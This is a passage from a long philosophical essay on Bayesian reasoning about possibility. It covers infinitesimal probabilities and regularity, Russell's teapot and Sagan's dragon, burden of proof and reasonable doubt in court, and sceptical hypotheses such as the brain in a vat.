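In *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, Howson (2019) rejects line 2. A happens in exactly one sequence, all heads, while B happens in two, because the first toss may be heads or tails. If every sequence has the same infinitesimal probability x, then A has probability x and B has 2x, which agrees with line 1. Howson points out that, decades before Williamson's paper, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg had in effect shown that this assignment is consistent with a fair coin and independent tosses.

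The assignment has a drawback that Howson (2017) had already identified in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*. In the standard mathematics of coin tossing, shifting a pattern along the sequence leaves its probability unchanged, but with infinitesimals this fails for endless patterns. Howson considers the failure acceptable because it is only infinitesimal, and so smaller than any error an experiment could detect. But the difference between x and zero is just as undetectable, and regularity requires us to treat that difference as important.

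Howson is right about the number of sequences, but Williamson was comparing physical events, and the second coin makes that comparison hard to avoid. A defender of regularity has to decide how probable C is. If it has the same probability as A, then of two fair coins tossed side by side from now on, one is twice as likely as the other to land heads for ever, only because somebody tossed it once before. If it has the same probability as B, then starting a second later doubles the chance of an endless run. Easwaran reports that Ruth Weintraub defended the view that the later run is more probable.

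*Evaluating the Infinite*, a 2025 paper, gives endless runs of tosses definite infinitesimal probabilities. Under its method, doubling the rate of tossing squares the probability of heads for ever. The calculation needs a starting point and a unit for time, and the paper suggests the Big Bang and the Planck time, an extremely short interval that physicists derive from the constants of nature. Fixing these avoids contradiction, but it makes the probability of heads for ever depend on choices that have nothing to do with the coin.

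Matthew Parker defends Williamson's conclusion in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*. He notes that if laws that are the same at all times determine the chances, then A and B must have the same chance, and that chance must be zero. He also gives an example that doesn't involve an endless series of events. A line runs from the centre of a dartboard to the rightmost point of its edge. A second line is one radian (about 57 degrees) anticlockwise from the first, a third is one radian anticlockwise from the second, and so on for ever. No two lines coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of full turns. Turning the entire pattern one radian anticlockwise moves each line to the position of the next, so the turned pattern is the old one without its first line.

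If probabilities are regular, the dart must be more likely to hit the original pattern than the turned one, because it might hit the missing line. So no regular distribution over the board can stay the same under rotation. Parker finds it physically implausible that a dart should be more likely to hit one of two patterns that differ only by a turn. Defenders of regularity can reply that the larger pattern ought to be more probable. But Parker also gives examples in which the two sets of points do not overlap and still cannot have the same probability.

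### Which infinitesimal

Even if the endless run of heads has an infinitesimal probability, the size of that probability is still in question. Howson concedes that the value in Bernstein and Wattenberg's construction is rather arbitrary. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) reports a related objection from the philosopher Alexander Pruss, that infinitesimal probabilities carry more information than any plausible constraints determine.

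Easwaran shows how an attempt to calculate the value goes wrong. Hyperreal numbers include whole numbers larger than every ordinary one. Suppose the tossing continues up to toss N, where N is one of these. The probability of N heads in a row would be 1/2ᴺ, which is infinitesimal. N heads in a row would include heads on every ordinary toss, so the endless run must be at least that probable. But for any infinitesimal, there is an N for which 1/2ᴺ is larger. The probability of the endless run would therefore have to be larger than every infinitesimal and smaller than every ordinary positive number, and no hyperreal number is both.

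*Fermat, Leibniz, Euler, and the gang* (2014) recommends fixing an infinitely large number N at the start and assuming the coin is tossed exactly N times. The probability of all heads is then 1/2ᴺ, and the probability of heads on every toss from the second onward is twice that, since there is one toss fewer. But this replaces an endless series of tosses with one that has a last toss, and nothing about the coin determines N.

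### Living with a credence of zero

Easwaran argues that none of the reasons for regularity is compelling, though he does not claim to have refuted it. One of those reasons is the worry that a credence of zero can never rise. This worry depends on defining the probability of one claim given another as a ratio, which is undefined when the second claim has probability zero. Popper, among others, treated conditional probability as basic instead. On that approach, someone whose credence in an endless run of heads is zero can still raise it to one half on learning that every toss from the second onwards landed heads.

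Someone with infinitesimal credences gets the same answer, because x divided by 2x is one half. They are also just as hard to persuade with ordinary evidence. After a million heads, the credence of x has grown by a factor of 2 to the power of a million but is still infinitesimal. In general, a hypothesis with an infinitesimal prior can become credible only through evidence that itself had an infinitesimal probability.

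This undermines the use of infinitesimals to satisfy Cromwell's rule. If astronauts return with cheese from the moon, there is a small but ordinary probability that they are playing a trick on us, so their returning with cheese has an ordinary probability too. If our credence that the moon is made of cheese was infinitesimal, it therefore stays infinitesimal. Lindley suggested a credence of one in a million, which the same evidence would raise measurably.

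The betting argument assumes that a person must regard a bet as fair when its price exactly matches their credence. Easwaran requires only that they be willing to buy below that price and sell above it. At exactly that price, something other than their credence can decide whether they bet. A person with zero credence in a claim can refuse to sell a bet on it for £0, because they might lose and could not win. The standard betting argument for the rules of probability still works under this weaker requirement, since those who break the rules face a sure loss even at slightly better prices.

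One might still think that a possible event must be more likely than an impossible one. Easwaran agrees, but denies that their probabilities have to show it. We might call one event more likely than another if it has a higher probability, or if it would happen in every case where the other would and in some further cases. The endless run of heads then ranks above a contradiction, although both have probability zero. Thong's *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity* (2023) gives a counterexample to this proposal and to similar ones by Bruno de Finetti and Alan Hájek. These proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but rank some other events wrongly. So a satisfactory ranking that uses only ordinary numbers is harder to state than it first seems.

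### Which sense of "possible"

Defenders of regularity do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Regularity Reformulated*, Tang distinguishes four versions and finds a difficulty with each.

| What "possible" means | Who states regularity this way | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Free of contradiction | Shimony, Kemeny, Carnap | It forbids people to be certain that they themselves exist |
| True in some way the world could have been | Lewis | It permits certainty that water is H₂O without any evidence, if water could not have been anything else |
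| Not ruled out by what the person knows | Stalnaker | It permits complete certainty about any ordinary fact the person knows |
| Not ruled out by what the person believes | Hájek, who rejects it | Becoming certain of a claim may be enough to satisfy it |

Hájek, an Australian philosopher, accepts no version of the principle that everything possible must have some probability. Besides a person's certainty that they exist, he mentions an all-knowing being, who would have a credence of 1 in every truth and could hardly be irrational for that. He also mentions an infinitely fine dart, where a credence of zero in its hitting a particular point seems reasonable.

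Tang's own version lets a person be certain of a claim only if reasoning alone can rule out their being certain of it and wrong. People may be certain that they exist, since nobody can be certain of anything without existing. They may not be certain that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, because they could be certain of that and be wrong. Tang admits the dart remains a problem. He suggests that having a credence of 1 and being certain may be different states, and that regularity should apply only to certainty. On that reading, a person may have a credence of zero in the endless run of heads as long as they do not rule it out.

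The choice matters to the neighbour who believes in ghosts. If "possible" means not ruled out by what people know, regularity helps only if nobody knows that there are no ghosts, which is what the neighbours disagree about. It is much easier to show that something is free of contradiction, and Tang's version would also forbid certainty that there are no ghosts. But both versions would forbid the same certainty about levitating wizards in another universe.

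### A credence with no lower limit

Regularity requires every possible hypothesis to have a credence above zero, but it doesn't specify how far above. One in a thousand, one in 10¹⁰⁰ and an infinitesimal all satisfy it. Its defenders can't add a minimum for everything possible, because only a limited number of rival hypotheses can have any given positive credence. Accepting regularity therefore need not change any practical judgement, unless the stakes are enormous, as in Pascal's mugging.

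Regularity also helps the other side, because it forbids the prior on which Popper's spell was certain to exist. That prior gave zero probability to the possibility that no spell works. But an infinitesimal credence in that possibility would not help much. If Jeffreys had given the law that the sun always rises an infinitesimal credence instead of one half, the 1,826,213 sunrises would have multiplied its odds by 1,826,214, but the odds would still be infinitesimal.

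Open-mindedness therefore requires more than regularity. Pruss (2021) argues in a blog post that for evidence to be able to confirm a hypothesis, we need much more than a prior above zero. If someone watched a coin land heads once a second for 80 years, about 2.5 billion times, this would multiply the odds that it has two heads by 2 to the power of 2.5 billion. A prior of one in 2 to the power of 3 billion is regular, but the hypothesis would still be extremely improbable after all those heads.

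Ordinary numbers may be enough for the hypotheses that people argue about. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that infinite series of coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice, and that for the cases that do, scientists can choose an ordinary probability measure that preserves enough regularity. For example, the hypothesis that there is a ghost in the attic can have a credence of one in a million or one in a trillion, and either satisfies regularity without infinitesimals.

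Suppose the neighbour wants the hypothesis to have a high enough prior that evidence could realistically raise it to one half. If the best evidence anyone could collect has a likelihood ratio of K to 1, the prior odds must be at least 1 to K, so the prior must be at least 1/(K + 1). If K is a million, at most 1,000,001 mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a prior that high, so a hypothesis can't be given one just because it is possible.

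## Russell's teapot: claims with no evidence for or against them

Regularity gives no guidance on how much credence to give a claim that nobody can test. The standard example is the British philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot. In *Is There a God?* (1952), Russell imagined suggesting that a china teapot orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars, and adding that it is too small for the most powerful telescopes to show. He wrote the article for the London magazine *Illustrated*, which praised it but, for unknown reasons, never printed it.

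Russell complained that many religious people expect sceptics to disprove their doctrines, rather than proving those doctrines on their own. Nobody could disprove the teapot's existence, but if he said it was therefore presumptuous to doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. He added that if ancient books affirmed the teapot and schools taught it to children, anyone who hesitated to believe in it would seem eccentric, although the case for it would be no better.

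Russell did not think the view that God does his best but is not all-powerful could be proved false. He wrote only that there was "no positive reason in its favour". Later writers have used the teapot to argue that people who lack evidence for God should believe that there is no God. The University of Notre Dame course handout *The evidentialist objection to belief in God* distinguishes the two conclusions, since "we should not believe it" is compatible with agnosticism and "we should believe it is false" is not.

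### A dragon that survives every test

Russell's claim included an excuse for the lack of evidence from the start. *The Dragon In My Garage*, a chapter of a 1995 book by the American astronomer Carl Sagan, describes an owner who adds excuses one at a time. A visitor who has come to see a fire-breathing dragon finds a ladder, some paint cans and a tricycle. The owner explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the owner says the dragon floats. An infrared sensor would not detect its fire, which gives off no heat, and spray paint would not stick to the dragon, because it has no body.

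Each excuse makes the dragon consistent with the failed test but also less probable. Suppose the visitor starts with a credence of one in a thousand that the garage contains a dragon of some kind, and expects only one dragon in ten to be invisible, one in ten of those to float, and so on for the other two excuses. After the fourth failed test, the credence is about one in ten million. Further tests will not lower it, because a bodiless dragon and an empty garage would produce the same observations, as the spirit and the spring did in the clock. If the owner had described this dragon in full at the beginning, no test would have counted against it, but its prior would already have been one in ten million.

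Sagan called claims that are immune to disproof "veridically worthless" and asked what it could mean to say that such a dragon exists. That goes further than Popper, who thought irrefutable claims could be meaningful. Sagan's milder practical advice was to return the Scottish verdict of "not proved" and reconsider if, for example, footprints appear in the flour while the visitor is watching. But a dragon that leaves footprints is not the one the owner ended up describing, so the visitor is staying open to a different hypothesis.

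### "It is there or it is not"

Someone who accepts all this may still say that, with no evidence on either side, the teapot is either there or not there, so the chance is fifty-fifty. This rule contradicts itself as soon as we apply it to several claims. Pick one particular orbit and consider three:

- The only object in this orbit is a teapot.
- The only object in this orbit is a kettle.
- The only object in this orbit is a cup.

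A rule that gives every claim with no evidence for or against it a probability of 1/2, because the claim is either true or not, can produce impossible results. If there are three such claims and no two can be true together, their probabilities add up to 3/2, but the total cannot exceed 1.

Giving a probability of 1/2 to every claim with no evidence for or against it leads to a contradiction, even if the claims are only about teapots. The rule gives 1/2 to "There is a blue teapot and no other in this orbit" and 1/2 to the same claim about a teapot that is not blue. These claims cannot both be true, so together they give a probability of 1 that the orbit contains exactly one teapot, but the rule gives that claim 1/2.

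A defender might answer that people rarely make such exclusive claims, and that a teapot and a kettle could both be out there. The probabilities could then add up to more than 1 without contradiction, but the result is hardly better. Sharlow, in *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*, asks why Russell chose a teapot when a trellis, a seesaw or a breadbox would have done. If 20 such objects each have an independent 1/2 chance of orbiting somewhere between the Earth and Mars, the chance that none of them is there is 1 in 1,048,576, so we should be practically certain that at least one is.

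A defender who applies the rule to the teapot but not the kettle needs a reason for treating them differently. Dividing credence evenly among alternatives relies on the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how the alternatives are listed. We know a tossed coin has an even chance of landing heads because of its shape and the way people toss it, not because there are two outcomes.

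### Why the teapot seems improbable

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen used the coin against the opposite mistake. Bishop reports in *The Right to Believe* that van Inwagen pointed out he has no sufficient reason to believe a fair coin will land heads, yet he ought not to conclude that it won't. Alvin Plantinga, another American philosopher, made the same point in a 2014 *New York Times* interview with Gary Gutting, using the example that nobody infers the number of stars is odd just because there is no good evidence that it is even.

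A lack of evidence does not by itself justify either disbelief or a credence of one half. Yet nearly everyone thinks the teapot is not there. Van Inwagen attributes this to our background knowledge, which gives the teapot an extremely low prior probability. Plantinga spelled out some of that knowledge. A teapot could have reached such an orbit only if a country with a space programme had launched it. No such country would waste its resources that way, and if one had, we would have heard about it on the news.

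Plantinga argued that no country able to launch a teapot into orbit would waste its resources doing so, and that such a launch would have been in the news. The first claim underestimates how frivolous a launch can be. In 2018 the American company SpaceX sent a sports car into an orbit around the sun that stretches past that of Mars. The launch made headlines around the world, which supports the second claim.

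Sharlow tests this explanation by replacing the teapot with an oblong rock that has two craters. Nobody may have seen this rock, but space contains so many rocks of different shapes that we would be surprised if none were like it. A china teapot needs a potter to make it and someone or something to carry it off the Earth. The two claims are equally hard to check with a telescope, but they differ in credibility because of what we know about how rocks and teapots get into space.

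Russell's stipulation that the teapot is too small to see through a telescope therefore rules out only one kind of evidence. An empty view through a telescope is equally probable whether or not the teapot exists, so it doesn't change the odds. The history of spaceflight lowers them, so we have good evidence against the teapot even though nobody can refute the claim that it exists.

Sharlow concludes that using the teapot to argue for atheism is circular. The example shows that we should disbelieve things we already know to be improbable, which helps an atheist only if there are separate grounds for thinking God improbable. This is a fair criticism of those who use the teapot to argue for atheism, but not of Russell, whose point needs only one irrefutable claim that people may reasonably doubt. If anything, the background evidence against the teapot helps Russell, because it shows that an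 irrefutable claim can still count as very improbable.

Norwood Hanson wrote in 1967 that having no good reason to believe that something exists is itself a good reason to believe that it doesn't. In *Where's The Evidence?*, Antony applies this rule to consciousness in earthworms. There is no strong evidence that earthworms are conscious, so by this rule we should believe that they aren't. But there is also no strong evidence that a boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures lies somewhere above earthworms. By the same rule, we should reject that claim too, and so believe that earthworms are conscious.

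Hanson's rule needs a restriction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), a more promising version is that missing evidence counts against a thing only if we would expect to have evidence if it existed. Sharlow's examples fit this version. In folklore, leprechauns deal with people often and boisterously, so if they were real, they should have left some traces after centuries. An unknown species of small bird in the interior of the Amazon could easily have escaped notice, so the lack of sightings is only weak evidence against its existence.

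Eva and Hartmann remark that standard Bayesian theory has no established way to update on the absence of relevant evidence. In cases like these, though, we can treat the absence as an observation, as with Smith's silence before the picnic.

### Claims about why there is a universe

People who disagree about whether the Tooth Fairy, the teapot or the dragon exists can still agree about everything else in the world. Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, argues that this is not true of God. Theists think God explains why the universe exists and is the way it is, so atheists are committed to some other explanation. Garvey thinks the comparison with the teapot depends on an unstated assumption that atheism is the more plausible view to begin with.

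An atheist may reply that the universe has no explanation. Russell came close to saying this when he compared the argument for a First Cause to a story in which the earth rests on an elephant and the elephant on a tortoise, until the storyteller asks to change the subject. He also complained that physicists who infer a divine creation never try to show that it makes matters easier to understand. But unlike "there is no teapot", which leaves our picture of the solar system as it was, "the universe exists without explanation" is a claim about the whole universe, and it needs a prior as much as its rival does.

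Garvey's argument does not make God probable. It removes one shortcut to a low prior, and what the prior should be remains open. The British philosopher Robin Le Poidevin defends agnosticism on roughly these grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, his argument has two premises:

1. There is no firm basis for judging theism or atheism more probable before the evidence comes in.
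2. There is no firm basis for judging that the total evidence favours either.

He concludes that neither is known to be true. For the first premise, he says that a less specific claim is more probable because it can be true in more ways, but that nobody can show whether theism, broadly defined, is more or less specific than its denial. One way to support the second premise is to point out that atheism covers many different hypotheses, such as that everything is physical. To say how well atheism fits the evidence, we would have to average over all of them, and nobody has done so.

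Le Poidevin claims only that we have no good basis for ranking the two views, not that they are equally probable, as they would be under the fifty-fifty rule.

The encyclopedia notes a gap between these premises and the conclusion. Suppose we can't compare theism with atheism as a whole, but we can compare it with reductive physicalism, the hypothesis that everything is ultimately physical. Suppose also that theism starts out at most ten times as probable as physicalism, and that the evidence is a thousand times as probable under physicalism as under theism. Then physicalism ends up at least a hundred times as probable as theism, so theism has a probability below 1%. Both of Le Poidevin's premises could still be true. Theists and atheists disagree about whether the evidence is so one-sided, and the teapot analogy has no bearing on that question.

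### Burden of proof

Many people take the teapot to show that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. Antony traces the idea to Roman law. In court, a judge or established rules determine who has to prove what, but an ordinary argument has no such rules. The common suggestion that the burden falls on the positive claim does not work, because we can often restate a positive claim as a negative one. For example, "everything happens for a reason" means much the same as "there are no coincidences".

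Antony's more important point is that a burden of proof concerns who has to argue their case, not what it is rational to believe. Someone who denies that electrons exist may well bear the burden, but that does not allow the rest of us to believe in electrons without evidence. If the neighbour who believes in ghosts fails to make a case, the other neighbour has won the argument but has not learned how probable ghosts are.

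### Whether a claim is possible before evidence favours it

So far we have treated the teapot as possible, which it is on the standard account of epistemic possibility as long as nothing we know rules it out. In *A Positive Evidentialist Account of Epistemic Possibility* (2016), Bayer proposes instead that a claim is epistemically possible for a person if and only if the person has access to evidence that specifically supports it. On this account, the demand for evidence that philosophers usually apply to belief also applies to taking a claim seriously as something that might be true.

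This account would stop the argument from possibility at its third step, because a believer in ghosts would need some evidence to go from "you can't refute it" to "it might be true." It also fits the way detectives work, since they don't list everyone in the country as a suspect. Norton similarly holds that a claim is possible only if evidence supports it to some degree.

Philosophers who discuss what could have been, as opposed to what may be so for all we know, often assume that a proposition is possible by default. *The Possibility Bias Is Not Justified* quotes one of them, Rosen, who describes possibility as the "default status for propositions". The paper rejects that default.

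Plantinga's example of the stars is a problem for Bayer's account. If no evidence favours an even number of stars and none favours an odd number, then on that account neither is epistemically possible, although we know that one of them is true. The standard account counts both as possible, because we know neither to be false. Bayer has to reject that link between possibility and knowledge. *A Hyperintensional Approach to Positive Epistemic Possibility* (2023) also rejects it, because the link causes difficulties when applied to people who do not see everything that follows from what they know. Rejecting it may therefore be defensible, but the result about the stars still looks wrong.

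Bayer could reply that we do have evidence for each, since half of all whole numbers are even. That is reasonable, but it makes evidence easy to find. Someone could argue that old houses creak, that ghosts would make creaking noises, and that every creak is therefore evidence specifically for ghosts. By Bayes' rule that is correct if the noise is even slightly more probable with a ghost than without one. Ghosts then count as possible again, though our credence in them has hardly changed.

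Bayer's account also limits when we can call a claim "possible", but it doesn't lower anyone's credence in the claim. No evidence can raise a credence of zero, so a claim that evidence might later support must start with a credence above zero, whether or not we call it possible.

### Merely possible doubts in court

Courts have to decide how much weight a mere possibility deserves, because almost any defendant might conceivably be innocent. In 1850 John Webster, who taught chemistry at Harvard's medical college, stood trial in Massachusetts for murdering George Parkman, to whom he owed money. Searchers had found parts of a body in Webster's laboratory. His lawyers suggested, among other things, that Parkman had left the building alive.

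In Commonwealth v. Webster, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw told the jury that reasonable doubt is "not mere possible doubt", because everything in human affairs is "open to some possible or imaginary doubt". Jurors have a reasonable doubt if, after comparing all the evidence, they cannot say they feel "an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty" that the charge is true. Shaw also said that a strong probability of guilt arising from "the doctrine of chances" was not enough to convict.

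Many American courts copied Shaw's wording. The wording became a constitutional matter after In re Winship (1970), in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal cases. In Cage v. Louisiana (1990) the court reversed a conviction because the trial judge had equated reasonable doubt with "grave uncertainty" and "an actual substantial doubt". Jurors could have taken this to mean that an ordinary reasonable doubt was too small to justify an acquittal.

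Four years later, in Victor v. Nebraska, the court considered two more instructions. California's instruction repeated Shaw's sentence about possible doubt almost word for word. Nebraska's instruction, like Louisiana's, used the phrase "substantial doubt", but contrasted it with doubt arising "from mere possibility, from bare imagination, or from fanciful conjecture". The court upheld both convictions. It held that this contrast made clear that "substantial" meant "not imaginary" and did not set a minimum size for the doubt. The court also said that it did not condone the use of "moral certainty", a phrase whose meaning had changed since 1850.

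Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but preferred an instruction drafted by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Under that instruction, proof need not overcome every possible doubt, but jurors must acquit if they think there is "a real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. The instruction thus distinguishes a merely possible doubt, which jurors may ignore, from a real possibility.

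Massachusetts's highest court revised Shaw's instruction in Commonwealth v. Russell (2015). It modernised the language and explained "moral certainty" as the highest degree of certainty possible in human affairs, but kept the rule that the prosecution need not remove all possible doubt.

These rulings are about when to convict, so a juror can follow them and still have a credence above zero in the defendant's innocence. They also set a lower bar for a reasonable doubt than Bayer sets for a possibility. Under Nebraska's instruction, a reasonable doubt can arise from "the lack of evidence on the part of the state". If the state has shown only a motive, the defendant should go free without having to suggest another culprit. But a defendant's case isn't helped by saying only that a demon might have put the body in the laboratory.

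## The five-minute-old world and the brain in a vat: hypotheses that fit all the evidence

No telescope can refute Russell's teapot, but what people know about rockets counts heavily against it. What philosophers call a sceptical hypothesis fits even our evidence about rockets, because it implies that we have all our present memories, records and instrument readings whether or not they are accurate. If such a hypothesis is true, our experience is just as it is, but most of our ordinary beliefs are false.

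### False pasts and false surroundings

The English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse wanted to reconcile the geological record with a recent creation. In *Omphalos* (1857), named after the Greek word for navel, he argued that living things develop in cycles, such as egg to hen to egg. A creator has to start the cycle somewhere, so whatever appears first will show signs of earlier stages that never took place. A newly created tree would have rings, and Adam would have had a navel. By the same reasoning, a new Earth would contain fossils of animals that had never lived.

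In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell saw no logical impossibility in the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with people who remembered an unreal past. His point was that remembering breakfast happens now and does not logically require that breakfast took place. He called the hypothesis "logically tenable, but uninteresting".

A person in Russell's world is wrong about yesterday but right about the chair they are sitting on, while a brain in a vat is wrong about the chair as well. In this story, scientists keep a brain alive in a tank, and a computer stimulates its nerves so that it seems to have a body and move about in the world. The story is a modern version of the demon that René Descartes imagined in the seventeenth century.

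Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had always been in a vat could not correctly think "I am a brain in a vat". Its word "vat" would refer to things in its simulated surroundings, because it would never have had any contact with real vats. The argument does not rule out the possibility that scientists removed a person's brain last night, because that person's words would already refer to real things.

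### Evidence that a hypothesis entails

Suppose someone looks at the end of their arm and has the experience of seeing a hand. Call this experience E, and let H be a hypothesis that entails it, such as that they are a handless brain receiving signals that produce this experience. P(E | H) is then 1, so Bayes' rule becomes

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

Let H be the hypothesis that a person is a handless brain in a vat, fed the experience of seeing a hand, and let E be that experience. Since H guarantees E, the person's credence in H after the experience should be P(H)/P(E). P(E) is at most 1, so the credence can't fall. It rises if H had some credence to begin with and the person was not already certain to have the experience. With a prior of 0.001 for H and 0.1 for E, seeing what looks like a hand raises the person's credence in H tenfold, to 0.01.

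The same experience also supports the ordinary hypothesis. Suppose that "I have a hand and I see it" also entails E and had a prior of 0.099. Its probability rises to 0.99, so the odds favoring it over the vat are 99 to 1 both before and after the person looks. The other 0.9 of the person's credence was in hypotheses on which they would have seen something else, such as a hook, and the experience eliminated those. Finding a spring in the clock raised the credence in the spirit in the same way.

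In *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, McBride (2017) works through a more familiar case. A table is equally likely to be red or white, and there is a one-in-three chance that the light is red, which would make a white table look red. The table looks red.

| Hypothesis | Before looking | After the table looks red |
|---|---|---|
| Red table, white light | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Red table, red light | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| White table, red light | 1/6 | 1/4 |
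| White table, white light | 1/3 | 0 |

The probability that the table is red rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The probability that it is a white table in red light also rises, from 1/6 to 1/4, and the odds between the two stay at 3 to 1.

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, used this result to argue that looking alone cannot justify a belief. A fake hand here is anything that looks like a hand but isn't one, including a plastic replica or a vat's illusion. A real hand is not a fake, so nobody's credence that they see a hand can exceed their credence that they do not see a fake. In the example, looking has lowered the second credence from 0.999 to 0.99, so the person's credence that they see a hand is now at most 0.99. That is lower than the 0.999 credence they had before looking that they would not see a fake. White concludes that the appearance of a hand justifies belief in a hand only if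 the person has independent justification for denying the alternatives.

In *Probability and Scepticism*, Weatherson (2014) extends the problem to everything a person has experienced. Let E now stand for all of that evidence, and H for an ordinary conclusion from it, such as that the world is more than five minutes old. The minimal sceptical hypothesis is "E is true and H is false". If any piece of E had turned out otherwise, E would have been false, and so would the sceptical hypothesis. The hypothesis's prior probability is therefore a weighted average of its probability if that piece of evidence turns up, which is above zero, and its probability if it does not, which is zero. This average is lower than the first probability, so the hypothesis becomes more probable when the evidence turns up. The same holds for every piece of evidence that was not already certain.

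Popper and Miller's formula for "H or not-E" describes the same fact. This did no harm with the swans, because one white swan could still make the next more likely to be white. But here "H or not-E" is the claim people want to establish, that they are not deceived. If a rational person can't learn a claim from evidence that makes them less confident of it, then nobody learns from experience that they are not in a vat.

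Weatherson tests that condition on a lottery. A ticket wins if its 20 letters match 20 coin tosses, so the holder's credence in losing starts about one in a million short of 1. A friend who is certainly right says that the first 19 letters match, and the credence falls to 0.5. Another friend, whom the holder trusts to 99%, says that the last letter does not match, and the credence rises to 0.995. The holder now seems to know that the ticket has lost, yet is less confident of this than before the draw, when most people would have denied that the holder knew it. Weatherson replies that whether the holder knows this depends on whether the exact probability matters to the question they are considering. If it does, they still don't know, and if it doesn't, they knew from the start. Also, the last friend's report did make the holder more confident of losing, whereas no piece of evidence makes anyone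 more confident of "H or not-E".

### What a brain in a vat would probably experience

The calculations above assumed that the sceptical hypothesis entails our experience. In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Huemer (2016) denies that the vat hypothesis does so in its general form, which is that a computer is giving a brain experiences of some kind. Almost any experience is compatible with that.

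Huemer wrote a program that gave each pixel in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid a random colour from about 16.7 million. All 200 images it produced looked like static. The number of possible images has more than seven million digits, and hardly any of those images look like a picture of something. If every sequence of experiences that a computer could give a brain in a vat were equally probable, the brain would almost certainly experience noise.

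A sceptic will say that scientists do not choose experiences at random. Huemer agrees that it is better to ask what the scientists might want and be able to do. They might want the brain to feel pleasure, see purple, or live through a comedy, and most such aims make more sense than realistically simulating an uneventful life in the early twenty-first century. They would also need equipment that runs without noticeable delays and a program, perhaps billions of lines long, that runs without a visible bug. Huemer gives no figure, but thinks that in the vast majority of versions of the story, the brain's experience would differ from ours.

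One could object that the ordinary hypothesis also predicts little, since someone who perceives a real world might have been an octopus or lived on Mars. Huemer accepts that it doesn't predict the details of our experience, and he compares the hypotheses only on general features, such as that we seem to see lasting objects and never notice a glitch. To predict even these, the ordinary hypothesis must assume a world of lasting objects that obey laws. The vat hypothesis must assume this too, because it requires a brain, a computer and scientists, but it still doesn't predict that the brain's experience will be orderly.

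Huemer finds the same fault in the theory that God simply wills the planets to move as they do, a rival to Newton's theory of gravity. God could have willed any other motion, including one that followed the known laws until New Year's Day and then changed, so the observed motion is extremely improbable on this theory.

The pixel calculation needs some caution because it gives equal credence to every sequence of experiences, and the same assumption about sunrises made it impossible to learn anything. Under that assumption, the ordinary hypothesis would predict noise too. So the argument depends on the estimate of the scientists' aims and skills, which could be wrong by a large factor because we know only about human scientists.

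Huemer is aware that the principle of indifference can give conflicting answers. Suppose a 100-mile journey took between one and two hours. The chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread credence evenly over the possible times, but 2/3 if we spread it over the possible speeds. Huemer prefers 2/3, on the grounds that the speed explains the time. For the brain in a vat, he argues, indifference over experiences and indifference over scientists both favour the ordinary world, so a sceptic who disagrees must propose a third way of dividing the possibilities.

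### Writing our experience into the hypothesis

The sceptic can propose a narrower hypothesis, that a computer is giving a brain exactly the experiences we have. On the EconLib site, someone asked why we couldn't race the real world against a simulation of the real world, and Huemer agreed that we can always add assumptions chosen so that the vat hypothesis entails the evidence. The trouble is that adding them costs as much as leaving them out. If "coherent" means that the brain's experiences are orderly like ours, then

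P(vat and coherent) = P(vat) × P(coherent | vat)

The improbability has moved from the likelihood to the prior. The numbers in this table are invented and give the vat and the ordinary world equal priors.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of coherent experience | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brain in a vat with experiences of some kind | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 1 in a million |
| A brain in a vat with coherent experiences | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million |
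| A person perceiving a real world | 1/100 | 1/2 | 1 in 200 |

Either way, the odds against the vat are 5,000 to 1. Similarly, the excuses for Sagan's dragon lower its probability by the same amount whether its owner adds them one at a time or all at once.

Russell's hypothesis is narrow because in it the world begins "exactly as it then was". In a general version, the world would have begun five minutes ago in some unspecified state. Very few of the possible states contain newspapers that agree with people's memories, or trees whose rings match the records of dry summers. A simplicity prior would also count against the narrow version, since the shortest description of its starting state is probably the ordinary history that leads up to it, plus the claim that most of that history never happened.

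The narrow version also includes a starting time, so like each grue hypothesis it is one of endlessly many alternatives. The world could have begun six minutes ago, or last Thursday, or in 1066. Suppose someone gives as much as half of their credence to the claim that the world began at some point during its apparent history of about 13.8 billion years, and spreads that half evenly over the possible starting times. The chance that it began within the last hundred years is then about 1 in 280 million. The credence need not be spread evenly, but a person who puts most of it on the last five minutes needs a reason. Gosse had a reason for his date, since he took it from the Bible. The fact that a starting time can't be refuted is not a reason to favor it, and the same was true of the grue dates.

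Huemer admits that his argument does not count against every strange theory. If somebody proposed a mechanism that could produce only experiences like ours, he would take it seriously, as astronomers came to take seriously Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves. He would regard it as a new theory about the world rather than a sceptical one.

### Where a low prior could come from

The table gave the vat and the ordinary world the same prior. Huemer says he has very little idea what the prior of the ordinary hypothesis is, but he sees no reason to give the vat a much higher one, since the two are about equally simple and general. A sceptic could reject this, or could describe the vat in a way that makes its likelihood almost as high as the ordinary world's. So philosophers have looked for other reasons to think the vat improbable.

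Jonathan Vogel argued in 1990 that the ordinary hypothesis explains our experience better than a rival built to copy it. Two chairs cannot be in the same place because they are solid objects. In the computer that feeds the brain, the chairs are only entries in a file, and two entries could have the same position, so the programmers must have added a rule against it. The vat hypothesis therefore needs extra rules to match what the ordinary hypothesis explains without them. Vogel distinguishes this argument from dismissing sceptical hypotheses merely because they are sceptical.

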